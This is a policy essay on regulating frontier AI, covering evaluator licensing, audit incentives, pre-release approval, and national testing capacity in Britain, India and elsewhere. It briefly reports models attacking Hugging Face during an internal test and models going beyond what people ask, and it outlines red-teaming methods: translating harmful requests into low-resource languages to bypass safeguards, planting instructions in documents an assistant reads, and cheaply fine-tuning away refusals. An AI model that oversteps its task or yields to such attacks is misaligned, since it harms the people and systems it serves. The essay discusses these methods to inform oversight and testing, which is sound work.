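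Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modeled their proposed standards authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by American brokerage firms and can expel them from the business. But FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a White House plan for it stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The companies' own plan doesn't set out any enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Without enforcement powers or a federal supervisor, the authority would amount to companies choosing the standards for their own auditors.

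Britain has a state laboratory that tests models for the most dangerous abilities, and it is trying to develop a private market for more ordinary checks. In September 2025 its government published a roadmap for "trusted third-party AI assurance", which proposed a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for assessors and an £11 million fund for new methods, but didn't create a licence. An American licensing scheme might need similar groundwork, since officials can't easily judge an applicant's staff until experts agree on what assessors should know.

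### The case for private evaluators

Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, so a single state laboratory could commit the country to a poor method. Several private organisations could try different approaches, and the under secretary could withdraw licences from those that fell behind. Organisations could also specialise, because the FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment, such as the biology tests, while remaining responsible for the whole.

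Most people who can do this work are in the private sector, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out. Its authors include former senior AI officials from the NSA and NIST. Government salary scales make it hard to hire them away from AI companies, but an IVO could pay them more and charge the developer. A company just inside the bill's top tier could match the NIST testing centre's annual funding of about $10 million by paying its IVO 0.1% of what it had spent on AI over three years.

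### The case for state laboratories

A state laboratory can draw on secret intelligence, and some IVO staff could get security clearances to do the same. However, the Council on Foreign Relations warns that any organisation with early access to every leading model would be a major target for spies. Licensing several IVOs would give spies more places to attack.

The findings may also become state secrets. Suppose an evaluator discovered that a model could break into equipment used in most American power stations. Officials might want to repair the equipment before anyone else knew, and perhaps keep the technique for use against other countries. A state laboratory could handle such a finding more easily than an organisation whose report the developer must publish, even in redacted form.

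The main advantage of a state laboratory is that it has no paying clients, so no developer can take its business elsewhere after a bad result. But the laboratory answers to politicians, who may cut its budget or want a different result. NIST's testing centre seems to have stopped publishing results for particular models, though no paying client made it do so. Government testers may also hope to work later for the companies they test.

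### The race to the cheapest audit

Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI predicted that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Developers probably care much more about how bothersome an audit is than about its price.

Suppose a thorough evaluator charges $8 million and has a 30% chance of finding a fault that would delay a launch at a cost of $200 million. A lax evaluator charges $2 million and has a 5% chance of finding it. Choosing the lax one saves the developer $6 million in fees and $50 million in expected delay costs. Neither evaluator's fee depends on the result, so both would satisfy the payment rule in Anthropic's draft, but the lax one would get more business.

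Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are a warning about private evaluators. Banks paid rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities they were selling, and could switch agencies if they disliked a grade. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment by issuers was only part of the cause, because the agencies had also misjudged the housing market. But the agencies' official recognition from the SEC did not prevent the failure.

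Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide better evidence. Factories there chose and paid their own outside auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded a limit on soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also rewarded accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution.

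The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Soot is also much easier to measure again than a model's tendency to deceive its operators.

### Which remedies would work?

Licences can exclude incompetent evaluators, but the rating agencies' failures show that official approval doesn't remove the desire to please a client. The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke licences gives evaluators more reason to be rigorous than recognition alone would. But catastrophes are rare, so a lax IVO could verify models for years before an obvious failure exposed it. Publishing the reports would help if readers could tell good work from bad, but investors relied on flawed credit ratings that were also public.

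The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that the standards defining "safe" and "tested" be funded only from outside the industry, with companies paying for shared testing tools instead. This would stop developers from using their funding to get a lenient standard, which is a risk with the Standards Authority. But even if the standard were good, a developer could still choose the evaluator that applied it least strictly.

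The evidence from Gujarat supports taking that choice away from developers. They could pay into a common fund, and the under secretary could assign an IVO to each of them. Congress would probably have to amend the FRONTIER Act to do this, because under the bill developers hire their own. Assignment would also be difficult if only two or three organisations qualified, or if only one of them understood biological weapons. After the financial crisis, Congress asked the SEC to consider having an independent body assign rating agencies, but the SEC never adopted such a system.

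Repeating some of the tests would be easier to introduce. The FRONTIER Act already lets the under secretary order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, though it doesn't require random checks. NIST's testing centre could do these, and other agencies could add classified tests. If the centre repeated one in ten tests at random, an IVO that had cut corners on 20 tests would have about an 88% chance of having at least one repeated. The centre would need testers skilled enough to recognise a poor test, so a government that licensed private evaluators would still need a good laboratory of its own.

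## Should a model need government approval before release?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could launch a model that its evaluator considered dangerous unless the Secretary of Commerce stepped in. An approval rule would instead keep the model off the market until officials agreed to its release. In late 2026 India's government was reportedly considering compulsory tests before release, and a British minister had just rejected them. Compulsory testing differs from compulsory approval, though politicians often discuss them as if they were the same.

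### Testing, disclosure and permission

A developer with a *duty to be tested* must evaluate its model or let someone else evaluate it, but can then release it whatever the result. A developer with a *duty to disclose* must give the result to officials or the public, but can still release the model when it likes. A developer with a *duty to wait* cannot release the model until officials permit it, as with public chatbots in China.

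If a test finished on 1 March and showed that a model could break into hospital networks, a developer with only a duty to have the model tested could launch it on 2 March and tell nobody. A duty to disclose the result might at least get hospitals a warning, but only a duty to wait would stop the launch.

It also matters what happens if officials do nothing. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must generally notify the government and wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials object. An aircraft maker has to wait for approval, however long that takes, so slow officials can hold up a new aircraft in a case where a merger would go ahead.

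| | Must someone test the model or assess its risks? | Must officials get the results? | Must the developer wait for permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, services for the public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea, the largest models | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States, federal law | No | No | No |
| Britain | No | No | No |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers without requiring government approval before release. The duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Certification is voluntary, but it may help a company win contracts because the act directs public bodies to give preference to certified products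 when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health care. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### The case for a veto

Some harm can't be undone. Officials can recall a faulty car, but not a virus that somebody has made with a model's help. The threat of punishment may also fail to make developers careful enough. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), argues that lawsuits are a weak deterrent to people who couldn't pay for all the damage they might do. A developer worth $50 billion would lose as much from a $50 billion disaster as from one costing $5 trillion.

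A veto also makes the developer responsible for producing the evidence, and the developer loses a week of sales for each week the evidence is missing. Officials who can act only after a launch have to find the problem, demand documents and build a case while people are already using the model. Officials with a veto can also be sure that a bad result will have some effect, whereas the Belfer Center researchers usually found no documented response from companies.

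Careful companies might benefit too. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its competitors remained free to release something worse. If every developer needed approval from the same officials, a company would lose less by withholding a model.

### The case against a veto

Delay also hurts people, though those people are harder to identify. Hospitals and banks use new models to find holes in their software before criminals do. If officials hold a model back for three months while criminals use an equally capable one from abroad, the approval rule has made those hospitals and banks less safe. Officials also have reason to be too cautious, because approving a dangerous model could end their careers, while delaying a useful one rarely would.

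A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the chance that a model would cause a disaster, c the chance that a review would detect and prevent it, and H the size of the harm. If the model would bring benefits of B a month and the review takes T months, the review is worth its delay when:

p × c × H > B × T

Suppose a model is worth $500 million a month, and a three-month review has a 30% chance (c) of preventing a disaster that would cost $200 billion (H). The delay costs $1.5 billion, so the review is worthwhile only if the probability of a disaster without it (p) is above 2.5%, or one model in 40. An equally effective one-month review would need a p of only about 0.8%. People who think a disaster could kill millions will put H far higher and accept a long review even when p is tiny. The quality of the tests also matters a great deal, because a review that can't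 detect the danger has a c near zero and delays the release while doing little to prevent a disaster.

Officials might also use a veto for purposes other than safety. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about the president could keep asking for more tests and never issue a refusal that a court could review. China's regulators openly use approval to control political content. In the United States, the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives companies some reason to doubt that officials would judge a model on safety alone.

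Requiring approval would probably favour large companies. If approval cost $20 million per model, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on each one, while a developer with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. Legislators can exempt smaller developers, but a small developer can also build a dangerous model.

### How well does the comparison with medicines work?

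On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before their commercial release. Metreweli compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The comparison implies stricter oversight than Metreweli proposed, because a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it.

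From 1938, a company could sell a new medicine in the United States 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. By the time the company withdrew its application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 in the United States. Later in 1962, Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that a medicine works.

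The requirement to prove that medicines work produced evidence that nobody had collected before. The FDA had experts re-examine medicines that it had cleared since 1938 for safety alone, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products, almost a third, ineffective.

The 1962 law also held back new medicines. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) calculated that companies introduced about 42 a year before it and about 16 a year afterwards. Critics pointed out that the number had started to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too, so the law can't explain the whole drop.

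Reviews were also slow until 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use them to hire more reviewers. The typical approval time for a standard new medicine fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to the GAO. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that getting medicines to patients sooner saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from medicines that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at 56,000 years at most. These estimates are a strong argument against slow approval but a weaker one against requiring approval at all, since the FDA got faster mostly by employing more people.

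The FDA aims to decide on most new medicines within ten months of accepting an application, or six for urgent ones. On the ten-month schedule, an AI model ready in September 2026 would reach the public in July 2027, by which time its developer might have replaced it twice. Open-weight models have been catching up at hacking so quickly that people could probably download an equally capable one before the review ended.

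Models also differ from medicines in ways that would make them harder to test even with more reviewers. A tablet doesn't change after approval, and it has a stated purpose, so researchers can count how many patients recover in a trial. Any harm is mostly to the people who take it, and a large enough trial can estimate how often it occurs. The worst harm from a model would probably come from someone trying to cause it, who could keep looking for a method that the testers had missed.

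A government could still adopt a much shorter version of the medicines system for a handful of the most capable models. The developer might submit its evidence, wait 30 days, and then release the model unless officials had refused in writing and given reasons. A court could review a refusal within days. The law would have to limit how often officials could restart the 30-day wait, even though such restarts kept thalidomide off the American market. Deadlines also carry a risk. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that medicines approved just before an FDA deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data.

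### India considers a law

In March 2024, India's electronics ministry issued an advisory, effective immediately, telling companies to get government permission before deploying certain AI models. The ministry withdrew it after sharp criticism, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank.

The government then argued that India didn't need a general AI law, but changed its position in 2026. In July S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulation, was now "regulating access to certain frontier models" (Prokerala, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within 30 days. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026)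 lists safety and restricting harm among the paper's themes. Two weeks later, Vaishnaw said AI's risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The clearest account of compulsory testing comes from Akila News (2026), a Gujarati-language outlet. It reported on 16 November that the government was considering safety tests for powerful models before their public release, possibly with separate rules for the most advanced ones. The public would have about 60 days to comment, and legislation might follow in parliament's Budget session early in 2027. Banking, stock market and telecoms regulators might add their own requirements. Akila News named no official as its source and stressed that nothing was final. It also did not say whether a developer would have to hold back a model that did badly, so the plan could impose any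 of the three duties.

By 6 December, the consultation paper from India's IT ministry (MeitY) was a month late. The ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Any government that tries to regulate frontier models faces this problem, since new developments will probably keep coming while it works on the rules.

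### Britain refuses

Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test models before release in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said the challenge would be if Britain legislated and then "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, also cites a report in *The Guardian* that officials fear a new regulator could cost UK AISI its early access to American models. Reynolds added that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

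The strongest form of this argument is about defence. A British law can't stop a criminal in another country from using an American or Chinese model to attack a British hospital. If the developer responds to the law by withdrawing from Britain, the hospital loses access to a model that the attacker can still use. British testers would also know less about what the attacker could do. Reynolds prefers to rely on existing regulators for each sector and seek an international agreement.

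Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, disagrees and thinks Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Recent events give him some support. Britain had no testing law when the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from UK AISI, so avoiding a law doesn't guarantee access. Passing one might still make matters worse, particularly if Washington took the companies' side.

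### How much leverage does a country have without leading developers?

A company deciding whether to leave a country will compare its profit there with the cost of complying, including the risk that other countries will copy the rule. Small demands from a medium-sized market can succeed. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. Italy had no comparable product of its own, but the changes were cheap and OpenAI wanted the customers.

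Developers can withhold models from even a large market because of its regulation. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that could handle images in the EU, a market of about 450 million people, blaming unpredictable regulation.

Developers would probably react differently to the three duties. Most frontier developers already test their models and let some outsiders do so, so a duty to be tested is a fairly light burden if it accepts work they have already done. Disclosure is a heavier burden because a bad result could embarrass the company or help its competitors. A duty to wait is the heaviest, especially if dozens of countries impose their own waiting periods. Reynolds's warning is therefore much more convincing against a long approval process than against a rule that a developer must submit its test results on the day it releases a model. South Korea has such reporting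 duties, though its fines of $20,000 are too small to give a large developer much reason to leave or comply.

A government can also use its own spending as leverage. Indian officials may tell critical departments, such as defence, to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026). India doesn't need a new law for this, and it could also make testing a condition of government contracts. The threat to stop buying foreign models is more credible if a country has alternatives. India is paying for 12 startups to develop 20 models, and one official said the best of them have up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, without saying how this was measured. A department that used them would still lose some capability.

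India's huge number of potential users gives it more to offer developers than most countries have. But CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) describes India as "not yet pushing the AI frontier", and analysts told CNA that its more immediate concern was wider adoption and managing the consequences. A government that badly wants wider adoption is in a weak position to threaten to keep AI out.

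### Models that anyone can download

The case for requiring government approval is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer can't take the weights back once people have copied them. A mistake with a closed model is often easier to correct, since the developer can add a filter or switch the model off. Metreweli wants independent testing to cover open-weight models too.

National rules also have the least control over these models. An Indian or British regulator could have refused to approve GLM-5.2, but Z.ai would still have put the weights online from Beijing. The regulator could forbid local companies to sell services based on the model and order websites to block the download. That might keep the model out of banks and government offices, but it wouldn't stop a determined criminal, who needs only one copy.

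An approval rule for open models would therefore mostly restrict a country's own developers, who could lose customers to foreign competitors while the dangerous ability spread anyway. Refusing to approve a closed model might also delay the spread by only the months it took an open model to catch up. That delay could still be useful if hospitals and software companies used it to repair their systems.

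Regulators would also have to decide whether modified versions of a model need their own approval. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. If each modified version needed new approval, thousands of hobbyists and small businesses would have to apply, while the people the rule was meant to stop would ignore it. Exempting modified versions would force officials to judge the original as though it had no protections.

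A partial answer is to regulate the order of release. A developer could offer a powerful model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. Officials would learn more from any misuse in that period than from laboratory tests alone, and the developer could still withdraw the model. Supporters of open models would object that researchers and small companies would have to wait longer for the weights, and that a developer without large servers might be unable to follow the rule.

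### Models that stay inside the company

A requirement for approval before release doesn't apply to a model that the company never releases. It would not have prevented OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test. The requirement could even make this problem worse by keeping models internal for longer. If approval took six months, a company's staff could use the model during that time while outsiders couldn't, perhaps to develop the next one. A company that expected a refusal might keep the model to itself indefinitely.

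Drug law once had a similar gap. Without FDA approval, the American company gave thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials, which the law barely regulated. Today a company must send the FDA its plans before it gives an experimental medicine to volunteers, and it can begin after 30 days if the FDA doesn't object. The equivalent rule for AI would cover when a company may start using a model, as well as when it may sell it.

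A rule requiring government approval needs a clear starting point. A developer may save hundreds of versions of a model during training, and officials couldn't approve each one. The requirement could begin when the developer first lets a model act on the open internet, or work on the developer's internal systems without a person approving each step. In either case, the model can do damage before anyone outside the developer knows it exists.

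Officials would find it hard to enforce a rule that companies need approval before using a model internally. They can see when a product goes on sale, but not what a company runs on its own computers, so they would depend on whistleblowers, embedded evaluators and the company's records. Requiring permission would also give the state a say in a company's everyday research, which is a much greater intrusion than control over sales. A duty to notify officials and show how the company will contain the model seems more practical for internal use. A law could also require a company to send officials the results of its alignment tests before its staff start using the model.

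## What would a ministry need to build a testing capacity?

A ministry that receives a company's test results needs people who can tell whether the tests were any good. Britain has spent three years building such a team at UK AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the institute until the prime minister abolished the department in July 2026. That month, DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

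The institute's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million a year from then until 2030, enough to "maintain current operations". In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million but didn't say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If it spreads the money over three years from April 2027, the annual budget will rise to £100 million.

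### What the money has to buy

A ministry needs little legal authority to test a model that anyone can buy or download. To test an unreleased model, it needs either a law or the developer's consent, and AISI has to rely on consent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. With either a law or consent, the ministry needs lawyers who understand the technology, because the access order or agreement has to specify which version of the model the testers get, how long they have it, who may see their questions, and what they may publish.

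Staff are probably the hardest thing to get. In its 2025 job adverts, the AI Security Institute offered researchers and engineers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top level, more than half of the pay was a special allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. Leading AI companies can pay several times as much, so the institute also has to offer influence. Its August 2026 advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, promised applicants "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. Another ministry could copy the allowance more easily than it could offer the same influence.

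Testing needs far less computing than training a frontier model. AISI has priority access to public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion, but a smaller laboratory could start with rented ones. If a server with eight suitable chips costs $25 an hour, running it all year costs about $220,000. The fees for closed models are also manageable. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack on Zero Energy cost $50, and at that price a laboratory could run 100 hacking tasks ten times each for $50,000. Training a model further would cost more.

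Hacking tests need an isolated network with live monitoring, and the laboratory has to protect its secret questions and any model weights that developers entrust to it. It also needs rooms where staff with security clearances can discuss intelligence. Britain publishes AISI's budget only as a single total, with no separate figures for these facilities. AISI needed two months of repairs after its accident in July 2026, which gives some idea of the consequences of doing this work badly.

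A testing laboratory needs few full-time biologists or professional hackers. A ministry can borrow hackers from its cybersecurity agency and pay a university to check whether a model's instructions for biology experiments work. But it needs at least one permanent expert in each field, because a generalist may not notice that a contractor's test is too easy.

### Japan, Singapore and India

| | Britain | Japan | Singapore | India |
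|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Central government | A public technology agency | Nanyang Technological University | Spread across universities and other partners |
| Size | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million in 2025/26 | About 30 people in late 2025 | S$50 million for its host centre in 2022 | About $2.5 million for safety in a five-year AI programme |
| Main job | Measure the dangers of frontier models | Coordinate ministries and guide companies | Research testing methods | Fund Indian safety research |
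| Typical work | Cyber ranges, uplift trials, attacks on safeguards | Testing guides and free software | Tests of applications and of Asian languages | Tools against bias and deepfakes |

The budgets aren't strictly comparable. Singapore's S$50 million covered all of the host centre's work on trustworthy technology, while India's figure is the safety share of the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024. That share was about 0.2% of the mission's budget, and computing got 44%.

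Japan's institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. It has no power over companies, and much of its early work was guides to evaluating and attacking models. In late 2025 the government said it wanted to double the staff quickly and eventually employ about 200. India's minister announced an institute in January 2025 on a "hub and spoke" plan, in which a small centre coordinates work at universities and other partners. This plan is cheap and uses existing experts, but a university department can't easily drop its other work to test a new model within a week.

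Singapore has concentrated on products that use AI. Its government launched AI Verify, a testing kit for companies, in 2022 and made it free for anyone to use and modify in 2023. Suppose a bank wants to check software that approves loans. It runs AI Verify on its own computers and supplies the software, past applications and the correct decisions. The kit might show that the software approved 90% of creditworthy men but only 81% of creditworthy women. It can also show which details of an application affected the decision most, and whether small changes to the data reverse it. Staff then complete a checklist about how the bank manages the system and provide documents as evidence. The bank gets a report with no pass mark, so it has to decide whether a gap of nine percentage points is acceptable.

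The original kit was for software that sorts or predicts. A second kit for products based on language models, Project Moonshot, followed in 2024. In 2025 Singapore matched 17 organisations that used such products with 16 specialist testers. The testers often had to create their own test data, and found that checking only the final answer could miss where a system had gone wrong.

This kind of testing helps a hospital or a bank choose and repair a product. It wasn't designed to detect whether the underlying model could hack into the bank's systems, and it can't do so. But for a country that buys all its AI from abroad, ordinary failures in hospitals and banks may be more common than catastrophic ones, and its government is better able to fix them.

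### A mid-sized country with 30 staff

A country of 12 million people with its own language and no leading AI developer might have a ministry that can hire 30 people. Britain's experience suggests that 30 people are enough to do useful work. Britain's AI Security Institute had just over 30 researchers in spring 2024. Its *Fourth progress report* describes tests the institute ran that April on publicly available models, covering hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act without supervision. The institute found that simple tricks defeated the safeguards of every model tested. But Britain could also draw on its intelligence services, and had announced £100 million for the project in 2023.

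A rough first-year budget for the smaller country might look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 30 staff at an average of £110,000, including pensions and employment taxes | £3.3 million |
| Rented servers and fees for closed models | £0.5 million |
| Secure rooms, an isolated network and monitoring | £1.5 million |
| Outside experts and paid test participants | £1 million |
| Translation, legal work and travel | £0.5 million |
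| Total | £6.8 million |

Except for the computing, these figures are little better than guesses, and land prices or wages could change them a lot. The total is about a tenth of AISI's funding in 2025/26. Almost half goes on staff, so lower salaries would save the most money, but they might leave the ministry with people who can run a test without being able to tell when it has failed.

The team's best early project would be to test models in its own language. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got past GPT-4's protections, compared with less than 1% for the English originals. Developers have had three years to fix this, but foreign testers may never have checked the country's language.

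The team could translate 300 harmful requests and put both versions to each popular chatbot. If a chatbot refused 95% of the English requests and 80% of the translations, the gap would be 15 percentage points, well above the margin of error of about 5. The test would take a few weeks and some good translators. The ministry could send the result to the developer and warn schools and public offices in the meantime.

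The second project would be tests in the country's critical sectors. If the electricity company plans to use an AI assistant that reads maintenance reports, the testers can hide an instruction to cancel a repair in a report and count how often the assistant follows it. They can also build a copy of a typical local hospital network and attack it with open-weight models. Since these models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, the results would show roughly what criminals could already do and give some warning of what they could do soon.

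The team can't test a foreign company's model before release unless the company agrees. A law requiring access might not help much, because the developer could withhold the model from a country of this size. Even after release, the team could test closed models only with their filters on. It also couldn't afford an uplift trial with 1,200 novices, and it would know little about nuclear weapons.

A ministry should ask partners for what it can't produce itself, starting with the detailed results of pre-release tests, including the settings and computing limits behind each score. It should also ask for secret question sets, designs for safe test environments, and a place for one or two of its staff to spend several months at a larger institute. The International Network gives members one way to make such contacts. In return, the country could offer to assess answers in its own language and copy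 the control systems in its power stations, which a developer or a British tester can't easily do. That help might eventually persuade a developer to share models early.

A country has reasons to build its own testing capacity, even though reading AISI's reports would cost less. The public versions omit much of the detail, nobody else is likely to test the local hospital network, and somebody in government has to judge whether a foreign result applies at home. A ministry that can hire only five good people should probably have them test the government's own AI products and leave frontier models to others.

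### Independence from ministers

AISI has no law of its own, so ministers can change it as they please. Kyle (2025), then the minister in charge, told MPs by letter that he had announced the institute's new name at a conference in Munich. In July 2026 Burnham merged AISI's parent department into another (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS*, 2026). Ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been assigned elsewhere (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026). At the end of November the institute's website still placed it in the abolished department. The US testing centre, CAISI, has been subject to similar political control.

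Closeness to ministers also has a large advantage, because it lets a testing body get a technical warning to the head of government quickly, which most regulators can't do. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Existing safety methods had "significant limitations", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and published it.

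But the letter supported a position that Burnham had already prepared. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and he proposed four principles for AI. A better test of the institute's independence would be a finding that embarrassed the government, for example that a model it had just bought for the tax office was unsafe.

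Britain already has a model for that in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic forecasts. Its independence has been written into law since 2011, and a committee of MPs can veto the choice of its chair. A testing institute could have similar protection, with a budget fixed for several years and a right to publish its findings unless disclosure would create a specific danger. Parliament would also need regular access to the institute's staff. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet AISI and had waited almost two months without confirmation.

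### Independence from industry

Most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at an AI company or hope to work for one. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Their experience is one reason the institute is good. But people hired from AI companies may find it harder to criticise former colleagues, or may have shares worth more than years of government pay.

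Moves from government to industry cause suspicion too. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took what a House of Commons committee called a "global lobbying role" with Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. The committee objected, citing a "clear conflict of interest". ARIA doesn't test models, but a future AISI director might get a similar offer.

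A ministry can make staff sell their shares in AI companies, keep them away from their former employer's models for a year, and delay any move to a company they have tested. Strict rules are harder to apply in a small team. If the team has two biologists and one came from OpenAI, only the other can test OpenAI's next model. The ministry may have to let the former OpenAI employee help, publish the connection, and ask a partner institute to check the result.

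Companies can also gain influence through donations. The British government is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory is separate from AISI, but the same government relies on AISI to evaluate the donors' models.

### Can one ministry promote and police AI?

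DSIT tried to do both. In the opening statement of its final annual report, the minister praised new AI Growth Zones and a fund for British AI companies but didn't mention AISI. The department's only published indicator for "technology you can trust" was the share of adults who had recently encountered harmful content online, which doesn't measure anything about frontier models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that the government had concentrated on AI's benefits for growth, although it had taken important steps on national security.

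The same people have often done both jobs. Leung was also the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited Leung with building the institute and establishing the Growth Zones. Oliver Ilott, who directed AISI in its first year, now leads the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The Cabinet Office announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) that the taskforce is meant to put AI "at the very centre of government".

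Supporters of this arrangement can argue that people who have seen the test results will promote AI more carefully, and that companies are more willing to share models with a government that wants them to succeed. Japan's experience with nuclear power suggests caution. Its nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 the government replaced it with a separate regulator. The comparison is imperfect because AISI has no power to approve or stop anything, but the conflict of interest would become much more serious if it did.

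The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's complaint that AISI has excellent technical staff but is disconnected from regulatory action, though a government witness told a UK Parliament committee that AISI often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. A separate regulator could use AISI's findings to make binding decisions without taking over its laboratory, so AISI's scientists could continue to work informally with companies.

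### From test results to defences

In September 2026 Narayan said that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" and that countries had to harden their defences. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the minister was most worried about cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and models that go beyond what people ask of them. A test can show that a model can break into a hospital's computer systems, but the hospital is no safer until somebody repairs its software. Such defences matter even more against models that a government can't keep off the market.

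The October spending plans follow the same logic. Besides the £120 million for AISI, the government promised £165 million for biosecurity (including the new laboratory), £60 million for AI tools that defend networks, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Together, these defensive measures would get almost two and a half times as much new money as testing.

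The need is growing. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November than in the previous six months combined. One of the targets was the government's work and pensions department. Some of the rise may come from victims getting better at recognising AI's involvement.

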